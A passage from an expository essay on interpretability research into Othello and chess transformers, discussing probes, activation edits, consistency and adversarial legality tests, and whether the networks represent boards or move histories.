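The most detailed study of failures comes from Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. They trained a 12-layer network on human chess games in the notation that gives only the two squares of each move, apart from pawn promotions. They then removed the piece that the network favoured and added up the probability it gave to every legal continuation:

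*P* = Σ *y*ᵥ, summed over every legal continuation *v*

where *y*ᵥ is the probability of continuation *v*. Without an edit, the network gave 99.7% of its probability to legal continuations on the real board, but only 41% to those that were still legal without the piece. Subtracting the linear probe's vector raised the second figure to 88.8%.

Editing with a random vector of the same length left the network's top prediction unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the probe's vector. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the edit and not just its size.

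The researchers also tried adding the network's activations from six tokens later in the same game, which encode a real position. The resulting predictions fit neither board well, with 55% of the probability going to legal continuations on the original board and 62% to legal continuations on the later one. Davis and colleagues suggest that such a vector contains too much information, whereas the probe's vector changes only what the edit requires.

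Edits based on sparse autoencoders failed almost completely. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope these features will correspond to separate concepts. Davis and colleagues trained probes on the features and translated the probes' weights back into vectors for editing, but the results were barely better than the 41% without an edit. The best of these probes still classified 88% of squares correctly, so fairly accurate decoding doesn't guarantee a successful edit. Davis and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder, which learns without labels, mixes unrelated facts about the position whenever this helps it rebuild the activations.

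Strength matters as well. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, removed pieces during the first 25 moves of 500 games and varied the size of the edit. At a suitable strength the edits succeeded 92% of the time, but the range of suitable strengths was narrow, and it shifted and shrank as the game went on. They approximate its centre at move *n* by

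*H*(*n*) = 0.3 + 0.7*e*⁻ⁿ

which gives about 0.56 at the first move, 0.39 at the second and almost exactly 0.3 from the fifth onwards. They conjecture that activations carry finer detail later in the game and that a large edit overwrites it.

Their measure of success has the same weakness as Karvonen's, because a network can score highly by not moving the missing piece. One example from Davis and colleagues avoids this problem. After e2e4 d7d5, the network gave a 75.8% probability to White's pawn on e4 capturing the pawn on d5. They then edited the encoded positions of two black pawns, moving one from d5 back to d7 and the other from e7 to e5. This left White's pawn on e4 blocked, with nothing to capture. The network now gave almost no probability to moving that pawn and 76% to moving the pawn on d2. The edit did not change the encoded state of e4, so the network must have combined information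 about several squares. This is only one example, though, whereas the Othello experiments check the full set of legal moves in thousands of positions.

### What a successful edit establishes

The Othello edits show that the network uses the information that the probe decodes, which decoding alone could not establish.

A successful edit doesn't show that the network organises the information as the experimenter does. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, edits that treated squares and colours as separate parts worked about as well as ordinary vector addition, so the results don't favour either description. Success in editing one kind of information also doesn't show that edits to another kind would work. *From States to Dynamics* reports that linear probes can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, but leaves it to future work to test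 whether using those probes to edit the activations would make the network break the rules.

The edits also don't show whether the state represents the board or the move history. A probe trained on labels for histories would have the same weights as one trained on labels for boards, so the edit would add the same vector and the network would predict the same moves. Similarly, making a frog dart out its tongue by stimulating its visual system would show that the frog's state controls its tongue, but not whether that state represents a fly or a pattern on the retina.

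Unreachable boards might seem to settle whether the encoded board represents a board position or the move history. If the encoded board as a whole represents the move history, then after the edit to D5 it represents a history that cannot exist. The position itself is possible, since anyone can put three black discs and two white ones on those squares, and the rules still determine White's legal moves.

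A defender of proximal content can reply that each square's state represents a separate fact about the history. Many histories leave a white disc on D5, and many leave a black one on C5. The edit combines facts that are never all true of the same history. This reply is coherent, but it needs a rule that takes an impossible combination of facts to the moves B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. The natural choice is the ordinary rule for legal moves, which applies to boards. That makes the board the simpler description of what the later layers process, but we need a theory of content to decide whether the board is also what the state represents.

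## Checking whether the model keeps one consistent board

In Othello, the position and the player to move determine which moves are legal, now and for the rest of the game, regardless of how the discs got there. If Othello-GPT's internal state is about the board, it should be the same whichever moves led to a position, and every later prediction should depend on it. The edits to single squares tested neither requirement, because each edit started from one history and the experimenters looked only at the next move.

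Researchers have since checked both requirements, some by examining individual parts of the network and others by comparing its predictions across many games. They found several lapses, which can be interpreted in two ways. On the patchwork reading, the network is a collection of local rules that usually produce legal moves, and nothing in it represents a board. On the imperfect-board reading, the network builds and uses a representation of the board through these local rules, but the representation is sometimes wrong and sometimes unused.

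### Rules for short lines of squares

After the attention step, each layer of Othello-GPT passes the activations through 2,048 neurons. Roughly speaking, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations and, if the result is high enough, adds a fixed pattern of numbers back to them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes a neuron in the second layer that other researchers had decoded in 2024. It follows this rule:

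If A4 was the last move, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

Suppose White has just played A4, so Black is to move and White's discs are "yours". If B4 and C4 held black discs and D4 a white one, the two black discs have flipped, all three discs are now white, and the rule gives the right answer. But the neuron's output doesn't depend on whose discs they were. White might have played A4 to capture a black disc on B5 along the diagonal, while B4 to E4 were all black and F4 was empty. Then no disc in the row flips, and the neuron shifts the model's representation of three squares in the wrong direction. Probes read a nearly perfect board from the later layers, so other parts of the network must usually correct such mistakes.

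This network's design favors rough rules. Exactly which discs a move flips depends on who owned them beforehand, which depends on all the earlier flips. But the network's best version of the previous board appears only in the later layers, so the early layers can't use it when they process the next move. The neuron avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the transcript has named B4 and C4. The rule's conditions are therefore all facts about the move history, although its effect is on the encoded board.

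*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* searched for such rules systematically by training a decision tree to predict how active each neuron would be. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is D5 mine?" Each prediction used at most four questions, which could be about the state of any square, the last move or the discs it flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to a pattern that makes a particular move legal. For example, a player can move to C1 if C1 is empty, D2 is "yours" and E3 is "mine".

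The researchers then tested whether the network depends on these neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced the neurons' outputs with the trees' predictions, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons. In a finer test, they chose two patterns for each of the 60 playable squares, either of which would make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons for one pattern. The move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of cases where only that pattern made the move legal, compared with 1.5% of cases where only the other pattern did. Without the 12 squares around the centre, where the computation seems to be shared among more neurons, the rates were 7.7% and 0.8%.

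The neurons are therefore fairly specific, but the network usually still predicts the move to some degree without them. The researchers conclude that it has other mechanisms they missed. They also cite work on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't follow rules of this kind.

The 2024 work called this picture a "bag of heuristics", which is misleading for the neurons that detect legal moves because it makes them sound like evidence for a patchwork. The rules of Othello amount to a list of local patterns, the lines along which a move can capture, so any system that checked all the lines at once would need something like a separate detector for each pattern. The trees also predicted the neurons about equally well from the board decoded from the network's activations as from the true board, as they should if these neurons take the encoded board as their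 input.

The early-layer rule fits the patchwork reading better. It applies only to the row that starts at A4, so the same capture one row down needs a separate rule. People who understand how discs flip can apply that understanding anywhere on the board.

### Legal moves before the full board

If every prediction depended on the encoded board, the network would have to compute the board before the legal moves. As the section on decoding described, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. They located the legal moves by applying the network's final classifier to each layer, and they counted the board as complete only once the probes had all 64 squares right. In some positions, the probes never did.

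This comparison is a slightly too strict test of the board, since a wrong disc in a far corner may not affect any legal move. Nanda and colleagues tried variants that did not require a perfect board and saw similar trends. They suggest that late in the game the network may combine whether a square is empty with a simple feature, such as whether the square lies on the border or is surrounded by the player's own discs.

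The patchwork reading predicts such shortcuts. However, editing the encoded board still changes the network's predictions in late positions, so the shortcuts supplement the board rather than replace it. The imperfect-board reading fits these results only if it no longer assumes that every prediction is computed from the whole board.

### Same board, same continuations

Another approach is to test whether the network's predictions are consistent with one another, without examining its internals. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) develops two tests of this kind. It starts by observing that a model can predict legal moves without keeping track of anything. In a simplified version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and may choose any column that isn't full. If the columns are 1,000 squares high, a model that always gives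 each column a probability of 1/7 makes a legal prediction more than 99% of the time, even though it has no information about the position.

Their remedy is to look at longer continuations. Let *L*(*s*) be the set of continuations that the model accepts after a move history *s*, where accepting a continuation means giving each of its moves a probability above 1%. If two histories *s*₁ and *s*₂ lead to the same board with the same player to move, the same continuations are legal after both, so a consistent model should satisfy

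*L*(*s*₁) = *L*(*s*₂)

When two histories produce the same board, a model should accept the same continuations after either. Vafa and colleagues call this compression. In chess, for example, e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 and g1f3 e7e5 e2e4 produce the same board. To test a pair of histories, *s*₁ and *s*₂, they sample 30 complete continuations from the model after *s*₁ and check whether it also accepts them after *s*₂. If the model rejects even one move, the pair scores zero.

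Distinction is the converse requirement that a model treat different boards differently. In the Othello game from the first section, White answered C5 with C6, after which Black can play C7, D6, E3 or F4. If White had played E6 instead, Black could play F3, F4, F5, F6 or F7. D6 distinguishes the two boards because it is legal only on the first, while F4 is legal on both. Some pairs of boards differ only in what is legal several moves later, so the test uses the shortest continuations that are legal from the first board and illegal from the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's behaviour that match real differences between the boards.

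Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained:

| Network | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random legal games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The version trained on random games behaves almost exactly as a system with one consistent board should, which is hard to reconcile with the patchwork reading. But the test used only boards that at least two of 1,000 random games had passed through. Random games diverge quickly, so nearly all of these boards must come from the opening. The continuations run to the end of the game, but the two histories differ only in their first few moves. The test therefore gives little information about histories that differ for 30 moves before reaching the same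 board.

The championship version's zero is less damning than it looks, because the test is harsh on a network that predicts expert play. Expert players avoid many legal moves, so the network should give those moves low probabilities. Some of these probabilities will lie close to the 1% threshold, where a tiny difference between two histories counts as a failure, and each pair of histories offers well over a thousand chances to fail. Legal moves below the threshold also reduce the recall score. The order in which people play their moves may also carry information about their skill, so even an ideal predictor of human games might respond differently to two histories that lead to the same board.

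A second experiment avoids the threshold. Vafa and colleagues let each network play out games with its top predictions, but replaced some moves with random legal ones, which they call detours. Without detours, both versions produced only legal games. With detours at 10% of the moves, the version trained on random games still completed 97% of its games legally, while the championship version completed 5%. Even with detours at 1% of the moves, the championship version completed only 66% legally.

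The championship version's 5% score under detours is about what its ordinary error rate would produce, although Vafa and colleagues conclude that it fails immediately. Its top prediction is illegal 5.17% of the time, and if such errors were independent, only about 4% of 60-move games would be free of them. Its perfect score without detours is odder. That score suggests that the network's own moves keep the game within familiar lines of play, where it makes no mistakes, and that it follows the rules less reliably outside them. For this version, that is better evidence of a patchwork than the compression score.

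Random training data doesn't guarantee consistency either. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on random routes through Manhattan, each described only by a start, a destination and a list of directions. The network scored 0.99 and 1.00 for distinction but 0.50 for compression. Its compression score was 1.00 when they looked only one turn ahead, so the inconsistencies appeared only further along the route.

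### Opponents that look for mistakes

Random detours might miss the positions where a network is weakest. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for such positions in chess. They call a model sound if its top prediction is legal after every legal history from which the game can continue, so one counterexample proves a model unsound.

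They trained 24 networks, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Six collections of games supplied the data: three of random legal games and three of games by people or chess programs. For each collection they compared four methods of training, including ordinary prediction of the next token. A program then played White against each network, always with legal moves. The strongest of these programs considers every legal move *a* after the history *s* and chooses the one that maximises

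max *M*(*b* | *s*, *a*), taken over all illegal replies *b*

where *M* is the probability that the network gives to a reply. In other words, it steers the game to wherever the network is most inclined to break the rules. It wins if the network makes an illegal move or declares the game over when it isn't. Each contest began with ten moves from a training game, and there were 1,000 contests per network. These are the results for the networks that learned from random games by ordinary next-token prediction:

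| Training games | Legal moves in unseen games | Random opponent wins | Steering opponent wins | Steering opponent wins by an illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 96.3% | 95.4% | 99.6% | 84.2% |
| 2 million | 99.1% | 85.4% | 99.9% | 69.5% |
| 10 million | 99.9% | 67.3% | 97.2% | 44.5% |

A network whose moves are legal 99.9% of the time in ordinary play loses almost every contest against an opponent that looks for its mistakes. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that none of the 24 networks is sound.

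The last column shows that more than half of the contests that the best of these three networks lost ended when it falsely declared the game over. This is a real error, since random games end only when the rules require it, but recognising checkmate is harder than finding a legal move, which makes the result less one-sided. Even with no opponent trying to mislead it, this network marked the end of the game correctly in only 68% of games that finished in checkmate or stalemate. However, an illegal move in 44.5% of contests is still a high rate.

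The networks trained on large collections of human games seemed much more robust. The steering opponent beat the one trained on 16 million games from Lichess, an online chess site, in only about 39% of games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this network did well by staying close to familiar positions, so they replaced the ten opening moves with 20, 40 or 60 random legal ones. The opponent's success rate rose to 67%, 79% and 86%, respectively. The championship version of Othello-GPT also depended on games staying close to its training data to play legally.

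Soundness is a demanding standard, however. People who know the rules of chess occasionally make illegal moves, and nobody concludes that they have no idea of the board. A state that represents something must be able to misrepresent it, so errors alone can't show that the model has no representation of the board. It matters more whether the model makes illegal moves because it represents the board incorrectly or because it fails to use a correct representation.

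Balogh and Jelasity built another opponent that chooses moves to make a board probe as inaccurate as possible. It did worse against the networks in the table than an opponent that moved at random. When it provoked illegal moves from the network trained on 10 million random games, 86% of those moves were also illegal on the board that the probe decoded. Training a network and a probe together made the decoded board almost perfect but hardly reduced the number of contests the network lost. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the decoded board plays no causal role in the predictions.

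That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Their probes read only the last layer, where a board would come too late to have much influence. Karvonen's edits to his chess network likewise had almost no effect at the last layer, but a large effect at earlier layers. Balogh and Jelasity didn't edit the activations, but they found that the changes to the last layer that would most improve the probe are almost perpendicular to those that would most improve the prediction. That could also happen if earlier layers had already used the board to score the moves. Their results show that a model can have an accurate board and still produce an illegal move, which fits a board that the model uses imperfectly at least as well as it fits a patchwork.

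### How often Othello-GPT breaks the rules

None of the tests of Othello-GPT described here include a comparable search for weak positions, but *From States to Dynamics* measures how often the version trained on random games breaks the rules when it generates whole games. The researchers sampled each move from the network's probabilities instead of always taking its top prediction. Of 1,000 games, 885 contained only legal moves.

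The paper also reports that the probability of an illegal move reaches 7.1% at move 58, which sounds as if one late move in 14 were illegal. But the figure is cumulative. If *p*ₜ is the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves at move *t*, the paper computes

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₜ)

for each game and averages the results over the games that are still legal. This is the chance of at least one violation up to that point, and it would grow with the length of the game even if the error rate never changed. The 115 games with a violation imply an average rate of only about 0.2% per move. The network's predictions do not fall apart late in the game, as someone might conclude from the 7.1%.

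Another experiment in the paper tests whether the encoded board changes when it should. The researchers collected 1,000 positions with two legal moves, one that flips exactly one disc and another that leaves that disc alone. They compared the probe's output for the disc after each move. On average, the log odds of "mine" against "yours" differed by about 14, a change in the odds by a factor of more than a million. The encoded state of a square therefore depends strongly on whether the last move captured the disc there, as it should if the network keeps its board up to date.

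The researchers also inserted illegal moves into randomly generated legal games and tested whether the network's activations revealed them. A linear probe on the sixth layer separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Accuracy was 78% when the probe also had to identify which rule the move broke, and it was lowest for moves to occupied squares. This is surprising because such moves should be the easiest to spot from a board. One explanation is that the training data contained no illegal moves, so nothing in training rewarded the network for detecting them.

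A cruder detector needed no labelled examples. It measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next and looked for a drop in that distance. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranked the illegal one higher 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither detector shows that the network uses this information.

### When training includes the board

If networks become unreliable in unfamiliar positions because they have no board state, networks trained to report the board should not have this problem. We can check this with the networks from *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026), which were trained on 10 million human games to output the complete position after every move. Each answer consists of 75 labels, 64 for the squares and the rest for details such as castling rights and whose turn it is, and counts as correct only if every label is right.

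The tests used new human games, random legal games, and random games cut to the lengths of the human ones. Performance on the human games had largely levelled off by about 18 million parameters. On the random games of matching length, the designs still performed differently even at the largest size, about 43 million parameters. Some networks therefore still had faults that the human games no longer revealed.

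Architecture mattered most in small networks. At about 3 and 8 million parameters, transformers did much worse than recurrent networks, which carry a state forward and revise it with each move. A recurrent network can come close to applying the update rule *U* once per move, whereas a transformer has to reconstruct the position from the whole history in a fixed number of layers. This gives some support to the idea that rough local rules reflect how transformers compute a board, rather than showing that they don't have one.

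These networks learned from correct boards, so they aren't evidence of what a network learns from transcripts alone. But they show that a system can output whole boards with high accuracy in familiar games and still be less reliable in unfamiliar ones. Poor performance on random positions is therefore weak evidence that a network has no board state.

### A patchwork or an imperfect board

For the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games, the evidence favours an imperfect board over a patchwork of local rules. A patchwork could explain the crude rule for A4 and the late-game shortcuts, but it is a weaker explanation for the compression score of 0.98, the games that stay legal despite detours, and the encoded discs that flip when the rules of Othello require it. If local rules together produce one state per square, correct most of their own errors and feed that state into later predictions,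 they are how the network computes the board state rather than an alternative to it. People see objects even though human vision also relies on shortcuts, such as judging depth from shading.

The case for one consistent board is weaker for networks trained on games between people. The championship version of Othello-GPT and the Lichess chess network both become unreliable when play leaves familiar lines. A patchwork of partial board states that need not agree would explain this well. But the edits to chess networks in the previous section changed the predicted moves, so these networks use at least some information about where the pieces stand. They may have such a patchwork, or a single board state that works in ordinary positions and breaks down elsewhere. The tests so far don't distinguish between these possibilities.

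Consistency also doesn't rule out a version of the proximal reading. A state that stays the same across all the histories leading to one board might represent the board, or it might represent that the history belongs to that group.

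## Telling the board apart from the move sequences that determine it

Experiments struggle to separate a board from the group of histories that lead to it, because in Othello the moves determine the board completely.

### Why no correlation or edit can decide

Let *S* be the move history and *B* the board state, counting the player to move as part of *B*. The rules of Othello define a function *f* from histories to boards:

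*B* = *f*(*S*)

In information theory, conditional entropy measures how much uncertainty about *B* remains for someone who knows *S*:

*H*(*B* | *S*) = −Σ *p*(*s*) Σ *p*(*b* | *s*) log *p*(*b* | *s*)

The sums run over all histories *s* and all boards *b*. Each legal history leads to exactly one board, so *p*(*b* | *s*) is always 0 or 1. Every term is therefore zero, and *H*(*B* | *S*) = 0.

The reverse does not hold. Several histories can lead to the same board, so someone who knows the board may still not know the history. This makes the full history a fairly easy rival to test, since a state that recorded every move in order would differ between two histories that end in the same board. The hard rival is the group of equivalent histories, which for a board *b* is

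*f*⁻¹(*b*) = {*s* : *f*(*s*) = *b*}

"The board is *b*" is true exactly when "the history is one of those in *f*⁻¹(*b*)" is true. If *C* stands for the group that contains the actual history, then *B* and *C* determine each other. For any activations *X*, it follows that

*I*(*X*; *B*) = *I*(*X*; *C*)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Whatever carries information about the board carries exactly as much about the group.

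The network computes *X* from *S* alone, so it has no other source of information about the board. Garg cites the data-processing inequality, by which a representation cannot carry more information about something than its input does. The same holds for a frog's brain and its retina, except that a retinal pattern can occur without a fly.

Editing the state doesn't separate the two readings either, because the network should predict the same legal moves, *V*(*b*′), whether the edited state is about the board *b*′ or about a history in *f*⁻¹(*b*′). If *b*′ is unreachable, *f*⁻¹(*b*′) is empty, but a defender of the history reading can still appeal to separate facts about each square.

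### Two orders of play, one board

The smallest interesting group has two members. Black and White can play C5, C6, D6 in that order, or D6, C6, C5:

| Move | First history | D5 afterwards | Second history | D5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Black) | C5 | black | D6 | black |
| 2 (White) | C6 | white | C6 | white |
| 3 (Black) | D6 | black | C5 | black |

Both histories end with black discs on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5 and white discs on C6 and E4. White can then play C4 or E6. No other history leads to this board.

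A network could group these two histories together without working out any flips. Each player has played on the same squares in both, so the network would only need to ignore move order. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) warn about this shortcut in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. In randomly sampled games, two histories almost never reach the same board unless one is a reordering of the other, so a model that only detects reorderings would seem to track boards.

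But the shortcut fails on other histories. In C5, C4, F3, E6 and C5, E6, F3, C4, each player makes the same moves, but White makes them in a different order. The first history ends with a white disc on D4 and a black one on E5, and the second with those colours reversed. As a result, E3 is legal for Black only on the first board, and F5 only on the second. To sort such histories correctly, a system has to track which discs flipped and when, and the obvious way to do that is to keep a record of the board.

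A system that sorts move histories correctly may not thereby represent the board. Similarly, a vending machine is in the same state after a 20p coin and then a 50p coin as after the same coins in the opposite order. The 70p credit that this state seems to represent is only a fact about which coins went in. The machine classifies its inputs, and we need not say that it represents anything further.

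Othello-GPT's state has more structure than the machine's. It has parts that researchers can edit separately, one for each square, and later layers combine these parts along the lines of the board. A bare label for the group *f*⁻¹(*b*) would have no such parts, which is a reason to think that the network does more than sort histories into groups. This evidence isn't conclusive, because each part can also be described as a fact about the history, such as "the history is one that leaves a white disc on D5".

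For Freeborn, a system that sorts successfully understands its target only if its internal model also tracks real regularities, supports reliable prediction and is coupled to the target by stable "bridge principles". The rules of Othello reliably couple the network's state to the board, but they couple it just as reliably to the group of move sequences that lead to that board, so requiring bridge principles doesn't favour either content.

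### Sorting histories by their legal moves

Experiments can test a coarser rival hypothesis, that the network's state represents the set of legal moves, *V*(*f*(*s*)), and not the board. After the single move C5, White can play C4, C6 or E6. White has the same three replies after D6, although the two boards differ on two squares. A network that only has to predict the next move could therefore treat the two positions as one.

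Probes don't rule out the possibility that a model represents the move sequences rather than the board. Vafa and colleagues point out that several different classifications of the input may be decodable from the same activations, and a standard probe doesn't show which of them the network uses. The edits to Othello-GPT don't rule this out either, because the experimenters judged them by the set of next moves.

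The 2025 paper therefore tests how a trained network generalises to a new task. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 histories, each paired with its board's label. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels and compared the network's answers on other histories. If the network generalises by board, it should always give the same answer for two histories that lead to the same board, and often give different answers for histories that lead to different boards.

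The researchers illustrate the idea with a line of five positions on which an agent can step left, step right or stay put. At each end, one of the steps is illegal. The three middle positions all allow the same moves, so a model could predict legal moves perfectly while confusing those positions with one another.

The Othello tests used five types of network, all trained on game transcripts. Four of them (RNNs, LSTMs, Mamba and Mamba-2) carry a state forward from move to move, while the fifth, the transformer, does not. The scores below measure how well each network told different boards apart. A score of 1 is perfect, and a network that always gave the same answer for both boards would score 0.

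| Network | Different boards, same legal moves | Different boards, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Every network was worse at separating boards that allowed the same moves than boards that allowed different ones. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks further to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often allowed the same moves as the true board. Vafa and his co-authors conclude that the networks often recover just enough of the board to work out the legal moves.

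That is the best evidence for the coarser rival, but it is far from showing that the networks encode only legal moves. A network that did so would score close to 0 in the first column, and none scored below 0.458. Boards with the same legal moves may also be similar in other ways. The boards after C5 and after D6 agree on 62 of 64 squares, so even a network that generalised from the whole board might produce similar outputs for them.

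Another result in the same paper favours the board. The researchers trained networks to report whether Black or White had more discs, which the legal moves alone don't reveal. A transformer already trained on transcripts was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one starting from random weights. The earlier training must have given it useful information about the discs beyond the current legal moves.

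The sample was also narrow. To prevent a model from relying on the shortcut of detecting reordered moves, the researchers used 210 ten-move openings that all lead to the same board, along with their earlier positions. This control is incomplete, because two openings may have different moves in their first five, say, and a model could still tell the resulting positions apart by which moves were played. On these histories, the transformer trained on transcripts was no better than an untrained one at giving equivalent histories the same answer (0.703 against 0.708). This is hard to reconcile with Othello-GPT's near-perfect compression score in the consistency tests, although those tests were based on the moves a network predicts and not on how it learns something new.

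Even if the method can distinguish the board from the set of legal moves, it cannot distinguish the board from *f*⁻¹(*b*), the set of histories that lead to that board. The method depends only on which histories share a state. The researchers see this as an advantage because their results then don't depend on whether a network codes discs as black and white or as mine and yours. But the board and *f*⁻¹(*b*) also group the histories identically.

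### Groups defined by what can follow

One could describe much of this sorting without mentioning squares or discs. Two histories are equivalent, in a new sense, if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. Groups of equivalent histories are called Myhill–Nerode classes, after a theorem about automata, which are idealised machines that move from state to state as they read symbols. By the theorem, any two states of the smallest automaton for a set of sequences differ in at least one continuation they allow. In their earlier paper, Vafa and colleagues treat Othello as such an automaton, which is why their tests compare whole continuations.

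The histories C5 and D6 belong to different classes even though White has the same replies after both. If White plays C6, Black can continue with C7 only in the first game and with B6 only in the second. Such differences may appear only much later in a game. In the simplified Connect Four, Vafa and his co-authors describe two boards that have the same legal moves and that no sequence of fewer than four moves can distinguish. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal from both.

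They also prove that a model which allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible history has recovered the whole automaton. A model that behaves perfectly must therefore eventually respond differently to histories in different classes. But a transformer receives the full history again at every step, so it could work out the legal moves after C5 and, separately, those after the sequence C5, C6 without ever having had a state that distinguished C5 from D6.

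Myhill–Nerode classes give the proximal reading a sound definition. The state could represent which continuations the history allows, and both the history and the continuations are sequences of moves. In Othello, these classes are slightly coarser than boards. All full boards fall into one class, whatever their colours, because no move is legal. Even with one square empty, a disc's colour affects the remaining legal moves only if the disc shares a line with that square.

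This suggests testing whether the network still encodes, late in the game, the colours of discs that can no longer affect any legal move. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes became less accurate towards the end of the game. The network may keep only what matters for later moves, or longer histories may be harder to process. If the network did keep these colours, it would be tracking more than the possible continuations. That result would still be consistent with it tracking the group *f*⁻¹(*b*), because each board has a different group.

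*Belief states* extend the idea to cases where the input leaves some doubt. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, consider sequences from a source that moves between hidden states. An observer who knows how the source works but sees only its output can assign a probability to each hidden state. This list of probabilities, *η*, is the belief state. After a new symbol *x*, it becomes

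*η*′ = *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*ηT*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where *T*⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of moving from each hidden state to each other one while producing *x*, and **1** is a column of ones. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples is a source that repeats 0, 1 and then a random bit. An observer who joins partway through and sees 0 followed by 1 knows that the random bit is next. If the observer sees 1 followed by 0 instead, the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next symbol has an equal chance of being 0 or 1 in both cases, but the belief states differ, and so do the predictions for later symbols.

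To see whether transformers keep such states apart, Shai and his co-authors trained one on a source that produces two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. The source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The researchers decoded the belief states from the activations with a linear map and measured the distances between the encoded states. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in these distances, while differences in the next-symbol predictions explained 31%.

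The way transformers work suggests why. Attention lets the computation for a later symbol draw on activations from earlier ones, so training can reward a network for keeping information that the next prediction doesn't need. Training cannot reward this in the last layer, because no later computation uses that layer's activations. Shai and colleagues indeed did not find the full pattern in the last layer alone and had to combine the activations from all layers. This may also help explain why the Othello networks grouped boards by legal moves when they learned new labels, since a network produces its answers from its last layer.

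Othello is a special case in this framework. If the hidden states are boards, the belief state *η* always gives one board a probability of 1. *η* is by definition a function of the input, and many inputs can lead to the same *η*. Finding *η* in a network therefore doesn't settle whether the network represents the board or the move sequences that determine it, even though the term "belief" might seem to favour the distal reading, since a belief is about something.

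### What transcripts leave open

Some facts about the board cannot be recovered from transcripts, even in principle. Othello-GPT's tokens are index numbers, and someone has to decide which square each number stands for. Suppose we reverse the order of the rows, so that the token for C5 now stands for C4, and move the starting discs accordingly. Straight lines stay straight, so the same moves make the same captures, and every transcript of a legal game remains one. A network trained only on the index numbers would therefore have no information about whether its games came from the layout that Li and colleagues use or from the World Othello Federation's mirrored one.

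Rotating or reflecting the board also gives a layout that fits the transcripts equally well. A square has eight such symmetries, counting the one that leaves it unchanged. We could then swap black and white throughout and let White move first, which makes sixteen descriptions of the physical board for the same set of transcripts.

The colour ambiguity partly explains the appeal of mine/yours coding. Whether a disc belongs to the player to move doesn't change when the colours are swapped, so the network encodes only the part of the colouring that transcripts determine. Similarly, a probe may show that neighbouring squares have similar codes, but which corner is A1 depends on the experimenter's labels.

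This limits the distal reading. If the state is about the board, its content can include only what the sixteen descriptions share, such as which squares lie in a line and which discs belong to the same player. The proximal reading avoids this problem because the network receives one definite sequence of tokens. But people who had learned Othello by hearing numbers called out also couldn't say which way round the board was, and we wouldn't usually conclude that they had no idea of the board.

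Chess adds a complication in the other direction, because the positions of the pieces do not fully determine the legal moves. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1c4 f8c5, White can castle, a special move of king and rook that is legal only if neither has moved before. If play continues e1e2 g8f6 e2e1 f6g8, every piece is back where it was and it is White's turn again, but White can no longer castle because the king has moved. Similarly, the *en passant* rule lets a pawn capture another pawn that has just advanced two squares, but only on the next move.

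A chess network that predicts legal moves perfectly must therefore group move sequences more finely than by board state, because legality depends partly on past moves that the arrangement of pieces doesn't reveal. If a network distinguishes two histories that leave the same pieces on the same squares, that doesn't show it lacks a board state. The difference might only reflect whether White can still castle.

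### One history, two boards

The link between history and board depends on the rules, so researchers can loosen it by changing them. *MetaOthello* compares ordinary Othello, which it calls Classic, with three variants:

| Variant | What changes |
|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | Only the two outermost discs in a captured line flip |
| DelFlank | Captured discs disappear, the starting position is more spread out, and a player can move next to any disc of their own |
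| Iago | The rules stay the same, but a different token names each square |

Suppose Black has a disc on A1, White has discs on B1, C1 and D1, and Black plays E1. All three white discs turn black under the Classic rules, but C1 stays white under NoMidFlip, so the same moves produce different boards.

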